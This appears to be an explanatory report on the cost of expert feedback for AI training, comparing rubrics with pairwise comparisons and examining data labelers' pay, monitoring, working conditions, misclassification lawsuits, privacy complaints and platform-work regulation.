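A developer can reuse a rubric when its model changes, but it has to buy new comparisons because each one covers only a single pair of outputs. In the clinical study, each rubric scored ten notes from each of seven versions. Spread over those 70 notes, the $29.50 cost of a rubric comes to 42 cents per note, plus a small computing cost.

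Suppose a rubric takes W minutes to write, a comparison takes c minutes, and an expert spends s minutes each time the rubric is applied. The rubric has paid for itself after

n = W / (c − s)

uses, if each use replaces one comparison. With 17.7 minutes for the rubric, 1.92 for the comparison and a model doing all the scoring (s = 0), n is 9.2. One rubric therefore costs the time of about nine comparisons. This is only an illustration, because it sets clinicians' rubrics against lawyers' comparisons.

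The rubric saves the lawyer time only if a model does the scoring. If the lawyer applies it by hand, s is 4.73 minutes, which is longer than the comparison takes.

The break-even point also varies with the work, and some rubrics take the ten hours or more that Dzieza and Field reported. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research reports, gives an idea of where such hours go: each of its 101 prompts has 20 to 43 criteria, and three experts worked on every set. Combining these times with the two comparison times gives very different answers:

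| | 1.92-minute comparison | 109-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 17.7-minute rubric | 9.2 uses | 0.2 uses |
| 10-hour rubric | 313 uses | 5.5 uses |

Tasks that are slow to compare are usually also slow to write rubrics for, so 9.2 and 5.5 are the more realistic figures. With either figure, a developer that tests every new version on the same tasks would quickly make up the time spent writing the rubrics.

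So far this section has counted only time, but a bad rubric's faults recur every time a model applies it. The legal experts in *JudgmentBench* wrote their rubrics before the answers existed, and nobody discarded the rubrics that failed to separate good answers from bad. The clinicians first compared notes to choose a best and a worst, then used that choice to test the rubric. A few minutes of comparison can thus keep the much longer time spent on a rubric from being wasted.

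*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models for law, combines the methods in the opposite order. Legal annotators write the rubrics, a model or a set of rules scores the answers, and an annotator then checks each pair. The benchmark includes only pairs where the annotator agrees with the automatic score. This makes the data cleaner but discards the disagreements, which are the best evidence that a rubric is missing something.

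Comparisons can also be reused. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports, with at least three judging each pair, and used their verdicts to train a model to write rubrics for individual questions. But if the experts favored longer reports, the model could include that preference in its rubrics.

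Comparisons give more for an expert's hour when a developer is making a single choice between two models and controls for response length. A rubric gives more for repeated tests on the same tasks, provided experts have checked it against their own comparisons.

### Reading less of the text

Both methods still require someone to read the material, and researchers have long looked for ways to reduce that reading. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tried having people judge only part of a summary. They also surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries.

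In one study, researchers divided 120 summaries of short stories and biomedical articles into clauses, and three freelancers marked each clause as faithful to the source or not. This was more consistent than rating whole summaries. For the stories, the standard deviation between freelancers fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then recalculated the scores using a random half of each freelancer's judgments. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but varied 30% to 40% more between freelancers.

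Checking half the clauses takes more than half the time, because nearly all the readers said they had to read the whole source anyway. Highlighting the relevant passages for them didn't improve accuracy or save time overall. For the novels in the study by Kim and colleagues, checking half the claims would save 1.1 of the 2.2 hours spent on each summary. If the checker must also spend six hours reading the book for a single summary, the total time falls by only 13%. If the checker reads the book once for five summaries, it falls by about a third.

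If only one clause is false, a reader who checks a random half of them also has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues saw little harm in this because the systems of the time made so many errors. The method becomes riskier as models improve. In the best model's summaries of novels, readers marked only 2% of claims as plainly unfaithful, or about one for every two summaries. Even checking every clause can't reveal what a summary leaves out.

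Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*) spared their labelers most of the reading by breaking books into pieces. Labelers at OpenAI needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The system split a typical book into about 200 passages and summarized each one. It then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarized each group, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At every stage, labelers judged a summary only against the passage or joined summaries it was based on.

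For the shortest passages, reading took about 2.5 minutes and each comparison took another 1.5. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, so with the reading time divided among them, each took an estimated 2.3 minutes. Writing an example summary took 6.5 minutes, including reading. Once the model had trained on several thousand examples, it also learned more per hour of labeler time from comparisons than from example summaries.

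Labelers save time by reading only a passage, but they lose context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, which the model mistook for a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance, but a labeler who sees only the passage can't know that. Clues in a mystery novel can look trivial until the ending, and a slow build-up of resentment may consist of details too small to appear in any chapter summary. A contract has the same problem when a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 80.

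Errors can also pass through the higher stages unnoticed. If a chapter summary names the wrong murderer, a book summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to its input, and the labeler should approve it. When Wu and colleagues had people read 40 entire books and rate the final summaries, the ratings were significantly lower than for any of the smaller tasks. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and its average was well below that of human summaries. Further training on the higher stages didn't help, perhaps partly because labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

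Later models had some of the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used a similar piece-by-piece method with models from 2023 and 2024, and readers who knew the whole books found that every model left out important events, details or themes. Even the strongest models gave too much weight to the ends of books. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) added passages from the original text when combining the summaries, which generally made the results more faithful. However, it relied mostly on automatic measures, and people checked the summaries of only one book because paying several readers to read more would have cost too much.

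## What are labelers paid, and why do the rates differ so much?

The most widely quoted figures on labelers' pay come from job listings. In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), cites even higher pay.

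These figures are the top rates for particular openings. EconoTimes cautions in *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* that they don't show how common such assignments are or how steadily anyone can get paid hours. Typical advertised rates are much lower. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects listings from dozens of platforms, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026.

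Even that median is based on advertisements, which may not lead to work. In GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, two journalists report collecting 5,770 postings by the vendor Mindrift and finding only 144 distinct jobs, or about 40 postings per job. Most of the workers they interviewed had waited months for a first task. Mercor also advertises before it has work to offer. According to one of its listings, *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)*, the company keeps one posting open per field and draws on the applicants when a project starts. The listing gives a rate of $90 to $120 an hour for comparable projects, but a successful applicant may still have to wait for work.

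### Company averages and what workers report

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that the company paid $95 an hour on average and that its rivals Scale and Surge paid about $30, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. By October 2026, Mercor's reported average had reached $110.

An hourly average doesn't show what people take home. In October 2025, Mercor said that it managed more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 per contractor per day, or $350 a week, which is less than four hours of work at $95 an hour. Some contractors probably worked full weeks while others had no work, so few may have earned close to $350. But most can't have been working close to full time at $95 an hour.

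Mercor's own guide for applicants, *AI Trainer Salary*, gives a much lower average of $31 an hour for US labelers in early 2026, based on several job sites. It puts entry-level work at $12 to $25, mid-level work at $25 to $53 and expert work at $75 or more, with some rates above $200. Cunningham's *Teaching AI to think* (2026) reports a similar spread in data from the payroll company Deel, which counted more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide, 58% of them in the United States. About 30% earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and only 6% earned $100 or more.

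US workers report some of the lowest figures. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, whose jobs include rating search results as well as training chatbots. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they work every week. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, but $15 is also at the bottom of the range that Deel found most common.

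The best-known pay figure for Kenya, from 2022, is less than $2 an hour, which workers earned for labeling data to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI drew criticism for this, as Goldman recalled in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024). *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey WageIndicator ran with Kenya's Data Labelers Association, found that women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and men 26,107 (about $200).

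WageIndicator didn't adjust these amounts for hours worked. If respondents worked 45-hour weeks to earn the $200, they made roughly $1 an hour. If they spent only half that time on their main platform, they made about $2. Kenyan pay therefore doesn't appear to have risen much since 2022, although the survey had only 57 responses and took place during mass layoffs. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover a self-employed worker's living and work costs.

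Figures for the Philippines conflict. Cunningham cites $15 an hour for data annotators there, while according to RemoteStack, a job-advice blog, some platforms pay $3 for a task that earns $15 in the United States. Both could be right if companies pay people hired through a payroll provider more than open platforms pay anyone who signs up. India has about 7% of the trainers in Deel's figures, but Cunningham gives no rate for it. RemoteStack lists starting pay of $5 to $25 at the platform Outlier for workers outside the United States, depending on the country. That range is too wide to show what a typical Indian labeler earns.

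| Labelers | Hourly pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | Advertised ceiling |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised ceiling |
| Software engineers | $120 | Advertised ceiling |
| All Mercor contractors | $110 | Company average |
| All listings on one job board | $50 | Advertised median |
| US labelers, all levels | $31 | Average from job sites |
| US data workers | $15 | Median reported by workers |
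| Philippines | $3 to $15 | Conflicting secondhand reports |
| Kenya | about $1 to $2 | Estimate from monthly earnings |

### What an advertised $21 is worth

A listing gives the rate for paid hours only. The effective wage also counts the unpaid ones:

effective wage = w · H / (H + U)

Here w is the advertised rate, H is the number of paid hours and U is the number of unpaid hours.

A US generalist on a four-week project at $21 an hour, the rate Mercor paid for tagging Instagram videos, would earn $2,436. This assumes 29 paid hours a week, the median in the US survey, for a total of 116 paid hours.

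Two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. In its guide, Mercor tells applicants to allow two to three hours for onboarding and initial tests. The survey's headline results don't include hours of unpaid training, so the example assumes four. One worker Dzieza interviewed had applied for dozens of jobs and gotten three, so the example also assumes 11 failed applications, at an hour each, for every successful one.

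| Unpaid time added | Hours | Effective wage so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $21.00 |
| Waiting, three hours a week | 12 | $19.03 |
| Tests for this job | 3 | $18.60 |
| Training | 4 | $18.04 |
| Failed applications | 11 | $16.68 |

The labeler actually earns 79% of the advertised rate. An expert with the same hours and an advertised rate of $150 would earn $119. About a quarter of the surveyed workers waited more than eight hours a week, and waiting eight hours lowers the $21 rate to $14.67.

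The tests, training and failed applications take 18 hours however long the project lasts, so a shorter project lowers the effective wage. Over six months, the effective wage would be $18.63 an hour. If the client stopped the project after two eight-hour days, it would be $9.88, even with no waiting.

Workers in poorer countries may lose more to unpaid time. In a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, respondents spent 22.7 hours a week on the platform, and 34% of that time was unpaid. With that share of time unpaid, a rate of $21 an hour would come to about $14 for each hour spent on the platform.

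Some labelers also work unpaid during the task itself. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. A labeler who still needed eight hours but was paid for only three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised rate.

The calculation may overstate the cost of waiting, since people at home can do other things until a task appears. But it leaves out the taxes and health insurance that independent contractors have to cover on their own.

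### Outside earnings and scarce credentials

What labelers could earn elsewhere explains much of the pay gap between lawyers and generalists, but it doesn't explain the gaps between professions very well. US lawyers earned a median of about $73 an hour in 2024, about 14% more than the $64 software developers earned, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet the top listed rate for civil rights attorneys was more than three times the top rate for software engineers. Lawyers in private practice may compare the offer with their hourly billing rate, which is far more than $73, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

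Scarcity probably explains some of the remaining difference in pay. A developer testing its model on civil rights claims can't easily use a tax lawyer, and some of the lawyers who do qualify are too busy or don't want to train a possible competitor.

However, a rare credential is valuable only while a developer wants it. Dzieza interviewed a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had steady rubric work for a year. In late 2025 the models became harder to stump, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke. A credential also raises pay only if the task requires it. Joan Kinyua, who heads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the GIJN journalists that annotators with doctorates get the same pay as everyone else.

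Differences between fields also contribute to a pay gap between men and women. In Deel's US data, male trainers earn a median of $50 an hour and female trainers $30. Women hold 55% of the psychologist roles but only 26% of the mathematician roles, and Cunningham attributes the pay gap to such differences in field. The published figures don't show whether men and women in the same specialty earn the same.

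### Location

The difference between $15 in the United States and $1 or $2 in Kenya is hard to explain by skill, since most of the Kenyan respondents had bachelor's degrees. On AITraining.jobs, 96% of the listings were remote, but only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. These location restrictions maintain the pay gap by stopping Kenyans from competing for most American jobs. Some restrictions have a practical reason, such as when the work requires knowledge of American law. According to Mercor's guide, projects limited to one country can pay more because the talent pool is smaller.

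AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates across platforms, which allows a rough test of how much location matters. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst-paying $12, a ratio of 25. Among roles open to US residents, the highest rate was still $300 but the lowest was $24, halving the ratio to 12.5.

But this was the most extreme category. In the median category, the highest-paying platform paid 3.8 times as much as the lowest-paying one across all countries, and 4.35 times as much among roles open to US residents. Large differences therefore remain even when the same person could apply to both platforms. The comparison of US-open roles understates the effect of location, since a job open to Americans may also be open to people in cheaper countries, with pay set for them.

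### The cost of screening

Vendors have to find workers and check that they are competent. Mercor, for instance, pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. A $300 bonus adds $15 an hour to the cost of a worker who stays for 20 hours, but only $1 an hour for one who stays for 300. In principle, a vendor should therefore pay more to keep people who have already passed its tests.

Vendors don't seem very worried about losing workers. Dzieza reports that many use AI interviewers and automated tests, so screening another applicant costs them almost nothing. They can also keep a surplus of approved workers without paying them. Because applicants do much of the screening work in unpaid hours, screening costs are a weak explanation for high advertised rates, at least in generalist work. Replacing a condensed matter physicist mid-project is presumably harder.

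### When the employer can set the price

A vendor can also pay less because its workers have no better job available. Economists call this monopsony power and measure it by the elasticity of labor supply, ε, the percentage by which an employer's available labor falls when it cuts pay by 1%. If workers can easily leave for equally good jobs, ε is very large.

To attract one more worker, an employer with this power has to raise the wage for everyone it already employs. The true cost of an extra worker is therefore w(1 + 1/ε), which is higher than the wage. A profit-maximizing employer hires until that cost equals v, the value of what the worker produces, so

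w = v · ε / (1 + ε)

With an elasticity of 10, workers receive 91% of the value they produce. With an elasticity of 1, they receive half.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) estimated ε for Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. They analyzed a large set of tasks collected from the site and re-examined five experiments that had randomly varied pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, which under the formula implies a wage of 9% of the value produced. This figure is how low an employer could profitably push pay, not a measurement of what employers paid, and many may never have tried to find the lowest workable rate.

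Mercor lowered pay for its Meta work in November 2025, when it ended Musen, an Instagram project that paid $21 an hour, and invited its workers to a new project, Nova, at $16. Workers told both Business Insider and Dzieza that the tasks were the same. Mercor called Business Insider's information inaccurate but didn't specify what was wrong. Its email to workers had promised steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, but a labeler would need to work 31% more hours at $16 to earn as much as before.

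If Mercor cut pay from $21 to $16, it would lose less than 3% of its labor with an elasticity of 0.1, and 42% with an elasticity of 2. Thousands of people joined Nova, and one told Business Insider that workers had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to. This suggests a low elasticity, but calculating it would require knowing how many people refused. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, and people there kept working. Mercor treats its labelers as independent contractors, which some of them are disputing in court.

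The 0.1 figure does not apply directly to experts, because a physician with a full-time job can ignore a bad offer much more easily than someone who needs the money for rent. Expert labelers can also choose among dozens of vendors. But about half a dozen developers buy most of the data in bulk, so those vendors depend on the same few budgets.

The differences between platforms also suggest that workers can't easily move to better-paying ones. Handshake AI advertised a median of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, while Invisible advertised $37. For law, the medians ran from $141 at IXO to $20 at RWS. If labelers could switch freely, the low-paying platforms would have to raise their rates or lose their workers. Some of the gap must reflect different work, since "medicine and nursing" covers both surgeons and nursing assistants, and the better-paying platforms may turn most applicants away.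 Confidentiality agreements also make switching harder. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that labelers can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what work they have done.

### Is expert pay rising?

Advertised expert rates seem to have risen since early 2025. A survey published that February by HireArt (2025), a US staffing firm, found that project managers were the best paid of four AI training roles, averaging about $47 to $62 an hour, so specialist trainers averaged less. In December 2026, the median listing for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. The comparison is rough because HireArt's sample differs from a job board's, but the gap is large.

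The rise in Mercor's average from $95 to $110 is weaker evidence, because it could have happened without anyone getting a raise. Suppose generalists earn $15, experts earn $115, and generalists do 20% of the paid hours, so the average is $95. If the generalists' share falls to 5%, the average rises to $110. The industry has been moving away from generalists. In the fall of 2025, Scale cut a team of generalist contractors, and Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 labelers as it shifted toward specialists.

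Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to reported that pay fell and demands grew as projects went on. One worker's third project was almost identical to her first but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less. This happens partly because vendors quote developers a price based on how long they expect the tasks to take. If the developer then changes the instructions and the tasks take longer, the vendor has to cut pay, make people work faster or accept a smaller profit.

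Both trends can occur at once because developers pay high rates for skills their models lack, and those rates fall, or the work disappears, once the models improve or enough people sign up. A list of current openings shows the new specialties but not the people whose old specialties no longer have openings.

Laid-off professionals should lower pay because they add to the number of applicants and may accept less when they have no other income. The supply of applicants has grown. In August 2025, the job site Handshake had 16% fewer postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per listing, and it was steering job seekers toward AI training work. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now critiques model outputs. None of this shows how much layoffs have lowered pay. Researchers would need to compare changes in labeling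 rates between professions with many layoffs and those with few, but the published medians cover too short a period.

The effect may be greatest in generalist work. One worker on the $21 Instagram project was a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work within a year. She labeled design work at first, but when that ran out she competed for a job that required no design training.

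## Under what conditions do labelers work?

Vendors such as Mercor hire labelers as independent contractors for one project at a time, and a project may last months or only a few days. Dzieza describes one worker's experience of three such projects. The worker, Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing, where AI then took over much of the work. Like most of those interviewed, she used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation. When she applied to Mercor, an AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

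Her first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to pay rent on a new apartment. When Mercor offered her a second project, the introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

The second project never had enough work for everyone. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone in the chat channel rushed to do as many as possible before a progress bar reached zero. Katya began leaving the dinner table whenever a notification came. Another worker, a screenwriter called Mimi, heard for five weeks in a row that her project was about to start.

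Developers buy data in batches and change their orders, so somebody has to bear the cost of idle weeks. A vendor that employed 300 people at $45 an hour for 29 hours a week would spend about $390,000 on each week without tasks. If they were contractors paid only for the hours they work, the vendor would spend nothing and they would lose the income. A screenwriter described the work as "the gig economy to the very extreme" in Dzieza's article, as quoted by Longreads.

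### Time limits and monitoring

Mercor monitors its contractors with a program called Insightful, which runs on their computers. It recorded the hours of Chris, a television writer, to the second and tracked everything he did on the machine. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. If Chris typed nothing for a few minutes, he got a prompt to say whether he had been working. Typing is an awkward measure of work for people who judge long documents, because a lawyer may spend two hours reading a contract without typing anything.

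Managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. Chris noticed that colleagues who mentioned going over the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He started switching Insightful off while he read the instructions, and if he ran out of time he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. Companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch labelers who secretly use AI. But when people hide their extra hours, the limit looks long enough in the vendor's records, so the vendor has no reason to relax it.

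The broadest figures on these conditions come from the survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, whose pay results appear above. They ran it between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then recruited through social media and worker networks. In the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told people that the results would support organizations trying to "build worker power".

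| Working condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| On call at times when there are no tasks | 85% |
| Find the standards for keeping the job somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Have a target time for each task | 69% |
| Several times a week or more, get tasks without adequate training | 46% |
| Consider their training highly effective | 15% |
| Have been through a suspension | 31% |

Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and this one wasn't random. About four in five respondents were employees of vendors rather than independent contractors, and many rated search results or chatbot answers for Google. The survey is therefore better evidence about generalists than about the lawyers and doctors Mercor recruits, although Dzieza's interviews suggest the two groups have similar complaints.

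More than half of the workers with target times felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work. One, who worked for the vendor Telus, had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours, and was not paid for extra time. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's labeling platform, had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,250-word essay would take all five minutes, leaving no time for grading or feedback.

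Some Outlier tasks expired after an hour, and labelers who hadn't finished earned nothing. On others, labelers had two hours to make a model misbehave and weren't paid if it behaved well.

### Review and removal

Other labelers usually review the finished work, and they may know less about the subject than the person who did it. A business specialist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down one of the specialist's answers on Outlier. Because appeals took up a lot of their time, managers advised labelers to raise their average by submitting more good work instead of appealing. An expert can protect their score by writing what a nonexpert reviewer will accept.

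Automated systems also flag workers, and vendors may suspend them until they pass another test. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of the community guidelines and got what looked like a template reply from support. The worker regained access only because a friendly manager intervened, and concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for losing it.

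Platforms have some reason to be vague about what triggers a flag, since exact explanations would teach cheaters how to avoid one. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had heard this explanation and objected that honest workers shouldn't lose their livelihoods without a reason because of scammers. A vendor could address her point without revealing its detection methods, for instance by having a person review every suspension within a few days.

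### Why people keep doing it

Many labelers like the work itself. Katya enjoyed her first project, found the models interesting and thought the pay was good. Chris's first few assignments were also pleasant and well paid. A rater at the vendor GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had enjoyed becoming skilled at judging a model's accuracy and tone, until her employer moved her to unrelated tasks without warning.

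Flexibility was the most common attraction in the survey. Respondents could work from home, take breaks and arrange their hours around children or medical appointments. About a third had a disability. One rater had given up a campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A more secure office job may not be a realistic alternative for someone in that position, which is why a vendor can offer poor terms and still keep such workers.

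About half of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% expected it to replace their own. Katie Williams, a video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was "training AI to take my job someday", according to AI Productivity.

### Disturbing material

Some labelers have to view or write about violence and abuse so that models learn to refuse or recognize it. In the survey, 70% of respondents reported that their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% expected to lose their job if they didn't sign. Opting out can also mean losing income. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured said there might be no work without such tasks.

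Sixty-two percent of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on such material. The survey included no clinical assessment, so it doesn't measure how many workers became ill. Several workers described exhaustion and damaged relationships, and one with complex post-traumatic stress disorder kept quiet about the effects for fear of being fired.

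Outlier workers have sued Scale, alleging that it assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Scale disputes the claim.

### Contractors or employees?

The main legal dispute is whether labelers are really employees, who in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks. Under the state's ABC test, a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from the company's control, does work outside the company's usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A vendor will find the second condition especially hard to meet because it sells labels.

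Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) summarizes his claim that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour but paid less or nothing when a task ran over its time limit. He also alleged that the company took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm's account of the case adds that Scale demanded unpaid training and was more likely to dismiss people who complained.

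Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 people qualified, the average payment would be $1,250 before lawyers' fees. The court has granted preliminary approval, so class members can usually still object or opt out. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* presents the size of the payment as a sign that companies like Scale struggle to pass the ABC test. But King & Siegel represents workers in such cases, and a company may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

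Clarkson Law Firm announced a similar suit against Surge AI in May 2025 (*Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*). The plaintiffs argue that Surge deliberately misclassified its labelers and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

A lawsuit in federal court in Texas, filed in May 2026, accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor responded that the worker who sued has to go to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Private arbitrators typically hear such claims one worker at a time, and their decisions don't bind anyone else.

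None of the three cases has produced a reported ruling on whether labelers are employees. Experts may have a weaker claim to employee status than generalists. California exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers, from the ABC test while they practice their profession, and applies to them an older test that is easier for companies to pass. A court would have to decide whether a lawyer who grades a chatbot's contract summary is practicing law.

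### The privacy complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, but each complaint concerns only one of them. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes allegations that Outlier ran tracking tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook while people worked, made them repeatedly verify their identity with face scans, and did not answer their requests for their own data.

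Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, counted up to 19 trackers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, in enough detail to replay a work session as a video.

Scale calls the complaints unfounded and says that Outlier discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. Fraud is a problem for the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European labeling accounts, including Outlier accounts. A buyer could use one to pose as a qualified expert.

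Scale's argument about agreement is weaker for screen monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined an Outlier notice from August 2026 under which the company may capture a worker's screen about once a minute. Scale's legal basis in the notice is its "legitimate interests" rather than consent. Workers who refuse can't do paid sessions on projects that require the monitoring. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

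According to the notice, this tool does not record keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. This is consistent with DiPLab's findings, because the web trackers are separate software. The screen images can include other tabs and notifications, which is a particular problem for experts. For example, a doctor who labels between appointments could expose a patient's message.

No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single authority leads the investigation, and regulators in the four countries could reach different conclusions.

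### What platform-work laws require

The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write its rules into national law. It covers online work as well as taxi rides and deliveries, and it applies to foreign platforms if people do the work in the EU. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and practice help determine which facts count, so the same labeler might be an employee in one country and a freelancer in another.

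Expert freelancers are more likely to benefit from the directive's rules on automated management, because most of these apply even to people who are genuinely self-employed. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons and review the decision on request. A European labeler suspended for three months with only a template reply would have a strong complaint. The directive also bans platforms from collecting data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. It allows a platform to check a person's face against their own ID, so it wouldn't necessarily stop the identity checks on Outlier.

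The directive covers only platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making, so an agency that assigns work by email would fall outside it. Workers also generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it, so they have to wait if their government missed the deadline.

Governments, employers and unions at the International Labour Organization (ILO) agreed in 2025 to work toward a binding convention on platform work, with final negotiations planned for June 2026. The draft covered workers whether or not they count as employees. But ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so this one could not be in force before mid-2027, and it would bind only the countries that ratify it.

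Kenya's Employment Act protects employees from unfair dismissal and entitles them to severance pay if they are made redundant. Freelancers get neither unless a court finds that they are employees in practice. The country's Data Protection Act gives everyone, including freelancers, some protection from important decisions made entirely by machine, with exceptions for contracts and consent. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal also allowed content moderators hired by a contractor to pursue a case against Meta itself in Kenya. But a Kenyan doctor who freelances as a labeler for an American vendor would still have few labor rights to enforce.

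### Unions and associations

Labelers have started to organize, mostly outside the best-paid expert work. The Alphabet Workers Union includes people employed by vendors to rate Google's products, and Kenya has a Data Labelers Association. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports that a panel of online data workers presented their grievances at a forum at the European Parliament in February 2024, where unions and campaigners were pressing for the EU's platform work directive.

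Contractor status makes organizing harder. US labor law protects employees who form a union, but it doesn't protect independent contractors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they jointly demand a minimum rate. EU competition guidelines, however, let self-employed people in a weak bargaining position negotiate together.

Secrecy also makes it hard to campaign about working conditions. Dzieza found that contracts forbid labelers to name the client, even to their colleagues. People discussing a project online sometimes invent a second code name for it, so that a project called Raven becomes Poe.

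### Do these conditions affect the labels?

Most of the evidence that poor conditions damage labels comes from workers' own accounts. More than 60% of the survey respondents with target times had skipped a task or passed it on because they didn't have enough time, and a third did so every week. This may protect quality if the task goes to someone with more time or knowledge, but if everyone has the same time limit, it probably goes to whoever is most willing to guess.

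Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training can then approve an answer's grammar and structure while missing a dangerous dose. The developer can't distinguish this label from a doctor's unless the rater's doubts are recorded.

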